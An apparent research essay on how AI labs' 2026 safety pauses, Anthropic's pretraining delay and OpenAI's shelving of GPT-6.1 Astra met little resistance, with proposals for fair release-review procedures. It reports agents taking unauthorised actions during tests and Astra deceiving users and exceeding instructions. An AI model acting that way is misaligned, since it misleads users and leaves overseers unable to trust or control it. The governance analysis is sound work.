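Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit called Fathom, argued that more researchers would leave OpenAI without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety or on the company's mission. Axios does not give their reasons for leaving, and Freedman is an outsider, so his argument is only suggestive. The threat of losing staff forced OpenAI's board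 to reverse a decision in 2023, and a similar threat may have encouraged management to slow down in 2026. People with bargaining power can protect a safety intervention if they want it.

Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to disclose a pause. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, it had argued that its most capable models would not require one as long as it followed its safeguards. On 1 September it disclosed that, after its own agents had taken unauthorised actions during tests, it had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of those models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of this work had resumed by then.

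Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. The engineers therefore knew what would end the disruption, and the workplace research suggests that people want this kind of information. The criteria also gave them a reason to finish quickly. Axios doesn't mention any protest, but complaints about a temporary reassignment would probably never have reached a journalist.

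OpenAI and Anthropic might have paused in much the same way without the letter. Nolan reports that the rogue agents prompted the letter, and the same incidents gave both companies an obvious reason to pause. Some people in the industry nevertheless credited the letter with these pauses. Roon, a commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Pacing the frontier success story?"

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

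OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had scrapped the launch, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain's explanation but does not identify who made the decision.

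This explanation was much better than the one OpenAI's directors gave in 2023. It named specific behaviour, and the person responsible for the subject gave it on the day the news broke. As the workplace research defines the term, it was mostly an excuse, because Jain presented the decision as the result of a test the model had not passed. But it came only after a newspaper had the story, and what staff heard beforehand is not public.

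There were also strong reasons not to fight the decision. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Customers therefore already had something new, although they missed a model that OpenAI expected to be much better at working without human help. But the safety problem was also a defect in the product, since few businesses would want to hand their work to a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

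OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Senator Blumenthal's office had sent its questions less than three weeks earlier, and the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Another incident would have been very expensive. Management could easily have decided to hold the model back for these reasons, without considering what staff would accept.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO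 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

He also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

Nothing had gone wrong, so Amodei could not offer an excuse for the delay. He had to justify it by arguing that a higher standard of safety was worth the lost time. Research suggests that justifications are less persuasive than excuses. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

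Some readers doubted that the delay set Anthropic back so much. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would surely expose a fake pause, which is reasonable to expect only if staff feel able to speak. A third thought that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about the same amount that autumn, in which case Anthropic may have lost little of its lead.

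Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice because of events. The Next Web gives an example of commercial pressure, in which Anthropic held back its strongest model over safety concerns earlier in 2026, then later released a version of it four days before filing to sell shares to the public. The released version may have been safer, but the example shows that management can end its own safety interventions without any revolt by staff.

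Little is known about what partners thought of the delay. Amodei announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had just gained many new shareholders with an interest in its growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues concluded that investors would not let the labs slow down. The six-week delay is a small counterexample so far, though investors have had little time to react.

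Anthropic's employees probably needed less persuading than most. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Mowshowitz notes that candidates who want to fit in have a reason to mention such practices. Even so, a lab that advertises caution for years is likely to attract people who will tolerate it.

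### Why the delays met so little resistance

| Decision | Reason the lab gave | What made it easy to accept |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, August | Safety work had to keep up with its models | It lasted two weeks and followed a serious incident |
| Anthropic's partial pauses, summer | Its agents had taken unauthorised actions | Most training soon resumed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deception and exceeding instructions | OpenAI had released three other models that month |
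| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | Better security and alignment | The chief executive supported it and staff were sympathetic |

Management made or backed every one of these decisions, so the results are weak evidence that legitimacy made the difference, even though the labs gave more specific reasons than OpenAI's old board did. Amodei co-founded Anthropic and runs it, so he has both the authority of position and the authority of leadership. Altman publicly defended OpenAI's August pause. Nobody had to persuade a popular chief executive's supporters to side with part-time directors.

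Many staff also seem to have wanted their employers to slow down. According to Mills's report, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026), many employees no longer believed that the companies' internal models could be released safely. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so this doesn't show what most staff think. But those who share the fear would see a delay as a good outcome. Workplace research found that fair treatment makes the least difference to people who like the result, so these employees might have accepted the delays without an explanation.

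Legitimacy may still have helped indirectly. Before any executive ordered a slowdown, the summer's incidents and the July letter had given staff a shared idea of why a lab might need one. When OpenAI shelved Astra, most of them probably understood the purpose, and that understanding is one of Barnard's conditions for accepting an order. Nothing had prepared staff in this way for Altman's dismissal. But this is a guess about what employees believed, and decisions that came from popular managers and required little sacrifice would probably have held anyway.

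In a real test, an outside board or safety committee would have to impose a long delay against management's wishes, at a lab where staff stood to lose money and had other offers. None of these cases comes close to meeting those conditions. Critics of the labs want much more than the labs have tried. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A researcher who willingly accepts a six-week delay might leave if the lab trained nothing new for two years, and an investor almost certainly would.

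## Building a process that staff and partners will accept

The delays at AI labs in 2026 were fairly short and had management's support. A board or safety committee acting against management would depend much more on how it reached and explained its decision, and would have to do most of that work before it had anything to announce.

### Criteria and evidence

A lab can start by publishing the criteria it will apply, such as the test result that blocks a release. Staff can then check whether the committee treats their model like earlier ones, which serves consistency, one of Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure. The committee can also truthfully say that a rule required its decision, an explanation people tend to accept more readily than an argument about the greater good. Similarly, the lab can give executives a written duty, such as telling the board about every launch and every skipped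 safety review. Directors can then point to a specific breach instead of a general loss of trust.

Published criteria make a lab less flexible and can expose it to penalties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. Such fines give a lab's lawyers a reason to keep the criteria vague.

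A lab may also rewrite its criteria when they become inconvenient. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy that depends more on what its rivals do. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Even if the companies are right about competition, an engineer whose model is held back by a published rule can reasonably ask why the lab doesn't rewrite that rule too.

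Independent investigation helps make findings accurate and unbiased. It takes time, and every extra interview makes a leak more likely. It can fail if the investigators depend on one side. At Market Basket, the law firm that investigated Demoulas also advised the directors who wanted him out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars outside reviewers of the company's risk reports from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, must approve the choice of reviewer.

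Independent evidence can also arrive too late. At Anthropic, the chief executive approves a risk report before it goes to the board, and outside reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment publicly. They may persuade the company to correct a mistake, but they have little influence on the original decision. Anthropic hopes to complete these reviews before the board sees the report, and may later require this.

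### Hearings, briefings and explanations

A chance to respond lets people be heard and may reveal that the committee has made a mistake, but it also gives opponents time to prepare. A hearing can fail because the decision-makers have already made up their minds or because nobody can find time for it. One organisation in a study of algorithm review boards stopped making every developer present a report to its board because this was too much work and too hard to schedule. An easier method is to send the team the test results, allow two or three days for a written reply, and record which objections changed the committee's view.

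Briefing important staff and partners privately before an announcement mainly serves interpersonal justice, since it spares them from learning the news with the public. It also tests the decision. If the directors ask a respected executive to defend a dismissal and the executive refuses, they learn of the objection while they can still change their plans. Briefings carry a risk of leaks, and a publicly traded lab must also avoid giving some investors market-moving news before others. Briefings can fail if the board chooses people by rank and forgets, for example, the small team that keeps the computers running.

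To serve informational justice, the board should write an explanation of its decision before the vote. Directors who cannot agree on a page of reasons may not be ready to decide. The explanation should include at least one fact that staff can check and admit what the board can't disclose. It can fail if someone in management contradicts it, as Lightcap arguably did when his memo to OpenAI's staff ruled out safety as a reason for Altman's dismissal. The board therefore has to agree on the wording with whoever will answer questions the next day.

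Reviewing a decision later makes it possible to correct mistakes. The main drawback is that everyone affected has a reason to keep lobbying until the review is over. Review fails if nobody publishes the result, or if the people who made the decision are the ones reviewing it. In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of its first year under its policy. The company admitted that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, but judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. That may have been sensible, but a sceptic could say that the company loosened a deadline after missing it.

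### What review boards and safety frameworks look like

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profits. Eight of them described a board that reviewed algorithms at their organisation. Five of these boards, all in health or finance, could decide whether an algorithm went ahead, but the only board at a technology company could not.

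Thirteen of the 17 mentioned tension between responsible AI and profit, the most common obstacle. Seven said that people saw governance as losing money because it slowed development. Ten said it helped to build on bodies and methods the organisation already had. Banks, for example, already had risk managers who reviewed financial models, so reviewing algorithms was a small step. In Suchman's terms, these boards could gain cognitive legitimacy from an arrangement that staff took for granted. An AI lab that grew out of a small research group has fewer such arrangements to build on.

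Six people mentioned support from leaders, and one said, in the researchers' paraphrase, "If your boss cares, you care." This is discouraging for a board that has to restrain the boss, because staff may not care about a concern the boss doesn't share.

The researchers conducted the interviews between July and September 2023 and deliberately recruited people who were likely to take part in this kind of governance. Nobody could give a clear threshold for a board's success. The study therefore shows what such boards look like, but not whether staff accepted their decisions or whether fairer boards did better.

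*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of twelve AI companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Companies could improve a lot by copying each other. One that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The gap was widest for governance, where the median was 20 per cent and combining the best practices would have scored 75 per cent.

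Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. In a dispute, staff can't defer to a body's right to decide if they don't know which body has it. But the researchers scored what companies had written down, not what they did, so a lab's score could be better or worse than its practice. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

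### Who can stop a release

Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version of its policy as current on 2 December. OpenAI's rules are less settled. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its April 2025 framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Reaching that threshold triggered stronger safeguards but did not prevent the release.

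| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
| What staff see | Full risk reports for at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted ones for other staff with regular clearance | On request, a summary of the test results and the group's advice, without highly sensitive details |
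| How staff raise concerns | Named or anonymous reports, with a choice of recipient | Reports under a separate policy on raising concerns |
| Appeal for a team whose model the lab holds back | None | None |

The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, oversees Anthropic's policy and must approve relevant decisions about developing and releasing models. The board and the Trust normally hear about a decision after the two officers have made it, but they must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous.

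OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the Safety Advisory Group as a group of the company's own leaders. The Decoder reported that the group can only make recommendations and that management makes the final decision. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its non-profit's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release. On paper, this gives the committee a clearer power to overrule management than any single body at Anthropic has. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If OpenAI adopts this, staff will have something specific to examine when the company pauses a run.

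In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework allowed the general release of a potentially dangerous model only after internal governance bodies found its safety case adequate. The December 2025 scoring found that only four companies described anything like an executive risk officer, and neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI was among them. Anthropic's staff therefore had the advantage of at least knowing whose job it was to answer their questions.

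Anthropic has the most detailed rules on raising concerns. It promises to investigate reports promptly, protect the people who make them, and update the board every quarter. A complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a director. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, pointed out that this channel covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

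These channels are for employees who think the lab is being careless. They are little use to an engineer who thinks a committee has wrongly held back a model, because the engineer isn't reporting a breach. Engineers in this position can lobby the chief executive or threaten to leave, which are the kinds of pressure that undo decisions. An appeal to a different panel within a week would give them another option. The panel should consider only whether the committee got its facts wrong or broke its own rules, or the appeal will become a second chance to argue about money.

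### Notice, secrecy and speed

Telling a powerful executive about an accusation gives them time to organise resistance, but saying nothing deprives them of a hearing. Paid suspension largely avoids this problem. The board suspends the executive without warning, hears their side within days, and only then decides whether to dismiss them. Market Basket's directors did roughly this in 2025. Suspension is still an aggressive step. A suspended founder can phone employees and investors, and staff may assume that the board has already decided. A firm hearing date and a real possibility of reinstatement help reduce that suspicion.

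Explanations can expose sources, so a board may have to tell some people more than others. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends giving critical information about internal models to staff with clearance and to relevant government agencies. Anthropic used to share its full risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance, but in July 2026 it reduced this to a minimum of 200 people, citing highly sensitive material and the company's growth. If each reader independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would still be about 18 per cent with 200 readers, compared with 2 per cent with 20. A report on one executive's conduct should probably go to far fewer people than a report on a model.

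People who haven't read the evidence have to trust those who have. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to judge whether its redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything that matters to a disagreement. After a dismissal, a board could similarly let someone whom staff respect read the whole file and assess whether the public summary is fair. This works only if that person is free to say the summary is unfair.

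The board's lawyers will often advise it to say as little as possible. The board could be sued, but the risk depends on what it says. "He told us on 3 May that the test was complete, and the testing company says it never began" is easier to defend in court than "he is dishonest", and it tells staff more. A settlement can also limit what the board says, if the executive agrees to leave quietly and both sides promise not to criticise each other. Anthropic has committed not to use such clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. A board that wants to explain a dismissal would need the same freedom.

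Some risks, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's servers, leave no time to consult anyone, and a normal approval process can be far too slow for them. In the study by Hadley and colleagues, a person in finance said that low-risk approvals could be almost instant but complex ones took two weeks to a month. At one health organisation, the full process could take more than a year. A lab could let any of several named officers stop a training run immediately, if a committee then reviews the decision within 72 hours and explains it to the team. People at four organisations in the study said that one person had the power to approve algorithms. The interviewees valued the speed and clear responsibility, but worried about conflicts of interest and a lack of different opinions. Reviewing each decision within 72 hours reduces the damage that one person's poor judgement can do. It will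 not help if officers start to call everything an emergency, so the lab should publish how often they use the power.

### Does asking staff give them a veto?

Many of the people a board might consult own shares in the lab and would profit from an early release. If the board needs their agreement, they can veto an intervention that would delay the release. Consulting them may also give them time to organise opposition.

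This objection is a good reason not to require staff consent, but it doesn't rule out consulting staff. A committee can ask engineers whether a test was sound, and whether a less disruptive measure would reduce the risk as much, without asking whether they want a delay. Their financial interest doesn't make their technical claims false. If they say the testers used the wrong settings, someone can rerun the test with the right ones. The committee should also hear about the drawbacks of a delay, but it can make clear from the start that staff don't get a vote.

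A lab can also arrange its approvals to favour caution. It might require several people to approve a release, so that any one of them can block it but can't force it. Anthropic does something like this when it asks the board and the Trust to approve a decision that relies on rivals' behaviour.

Staff with better offers can still resist a delay by threatening to leave, whatever the rules are. A fair process may persuade some of them to accept it, but the board can also reduce what they stand to lose by paying launch bonuses on the original date or extending the deadline for exercising share options. These measures are sensible whether or not money is all that matters to staff. They won't help much if the delay might destroy most of the company's value. The board must then use its own judgment, since no procedure can settle whether the safety risk is serious enough to justify losing the staff.

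If management controls the process, a lab could publish criteria, hold hearings and write considerate explanations while still releasing whatever it likes. Four of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed worried that responsible AI was partly marketing or performance. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures, but the review does not judge the substance of its decisions, so Anthropic could pass even if it followed those procedures and released a dangerous model.

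Outsiders could test whether the committee's decisions were sound by asking experts to review a sample of them. The experts would see the evidence the committee had at the time, but not what it decided, and say what they would have done. If the committee released several models that most experts would have held back, good minutes and polite hearings would not excuse those decisions. It would also help to know how often the committee has refused something management wanted. A committee that has never refused anything may be weak, although teams may also have fixed the problems before asking for approval.

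### A worked case: removing a chief executive

Suppose the outside directors of a privately owned lab suspect that its founder and chief executive told them a model had passed an external safety test that never took place. They have enough votes to remove him, and their lawyer confirms that he can't replace them. A law firm that has never worked for the company spends two weeks examining the records. The directors also ask the testing company, which states in writing that it never began the test, so their case doesn't depend on an employee who might face retaliation.

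| When | Who | What the directors tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | The proposed interim chief executive | The accusation and the evidence, with a request to defend the suspension in public |
| Monday, 8.00 | The chief executive | That he is suspended on full pay, what the evidence is, and that they will hear his answer in ten days |
| Monday, 8.15 | The main cloud provider and the largest investor | The accusation in a sentence or two, who is in charge, and when the inquiry will end |
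| Monday, 8.30 | The heads of research, safety and infrastructure | The same, with the main documents and time for questions |
| Monday, 9.00 | All staff, just before the public | What they believe happened, what they don't yet know, and what it means for pay and any share sale |
| Day 21 | Everyone | The decision, and which accusations turned out to be true |

Friday's conversation is the riskiest, because the interim chief executive might warn the founder. But if she refuses to defend the suspension, the directors can find someone else or reconsider. Learning this on Monday afternoon would be much worse. The directors should also be careful about what they promise. They can guarantee salaries, but they should say so if outside buyers can withdraw from a share sale.

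Suppose half the staff have signed a letter demanding the founder's return by Monday evening. The directors could bring the hearing forward, or let staff choose between two qualified investigators. Either concession would keep the inquiry going. If the founder then shows that a different company carried out the test, the directors can reinstate him and apologise without having to resign. If the evidence holds up, some of those who signed may change their minds.

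The plan could still fail if the cloud provider offered everyone a job on Tuesday, because the directors might lose most of the staff before the hearing. Before the suspension, they should discuss how many departures they would accept. A board that would back down at the first serious threat should probably look for a less drastic measure, such as having someone other than the chief executive report to it on safety.

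### A worked case: holding a release for 30 days

Suppose a publicly traded lab plans to release a model on 1 June. The lab has published a policy of not releasing any model that helps unskilled users break into protected computers in more than 5 per cent of trials. The new model does so in 9 per cent.

| When | Who | What the safety committee tells them |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | The team that built the model | The full results, with two days to find mistakes |
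| 28 May | The same team, at a hearing | The result of a second test by different staff, and which objections the committee accepts |
| 29 May, 9.00 | The team, from the committee's chair | That the release will wait 30 days, what counts as a pass, and how to appeal |
| 29 May, 10.00 | All staff, then the public and investors together | The type of risk, the limit and the result, but not the methods that worked |
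| 29 May, 10.30 | Customers who had planned around the launch | The earliest new date, and how long the old model will stay available |
| 14 June | All staff | Progress so far, including any bad news |
| 28 June | The team | The result of the final test |

At the hearing, the team might propose releasing the model on time to a few vetted customers. The committee should consider this seriously, since it could keep most of the safety benefit of a delay with less disruption. If the committee refuses, it should give its reason, for example that the lab cannot yet detect when an account has been stolen.

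Protecting the team from financial loss will probably cost the lab less than the delay itself. Suppose the lab expects the model to earn $5 million a day, and 60 engineers are each due a $100,000 bonus at launch. A 30-day hold would postpone up to $150 million of revenue. Paying the bonuses on the original launch date would cost $6 million, which the lab would have owed a month later anyway. But the engineers may also own shares, and the lab can't promise that the price won't fall.

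The committee also has to decide what happens if the model isn't ready after 30 days. If the hold expires, management can wait it out. If it continues without a new decision, staff will feel that the committee misled them about its length. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 had a condition instead of a date. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. A condition protects the public better, but customers can't plan for when the pause will end.

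The hypothetical committee could use both. The model stays unreleased until it passes, and on 28 June the committee must either approve it or publish a new explanation and date. Suppose the rate has fallen from 9 per cent to 6. The team will argue that this is close enough, and the sales department will agree. If the committee lets the model through, staff will remember next time that it did not enforce its own limit. If it extends the hold by two weeks, it can point to the limit it published before anyone trained the model, and to the progress the team has made.
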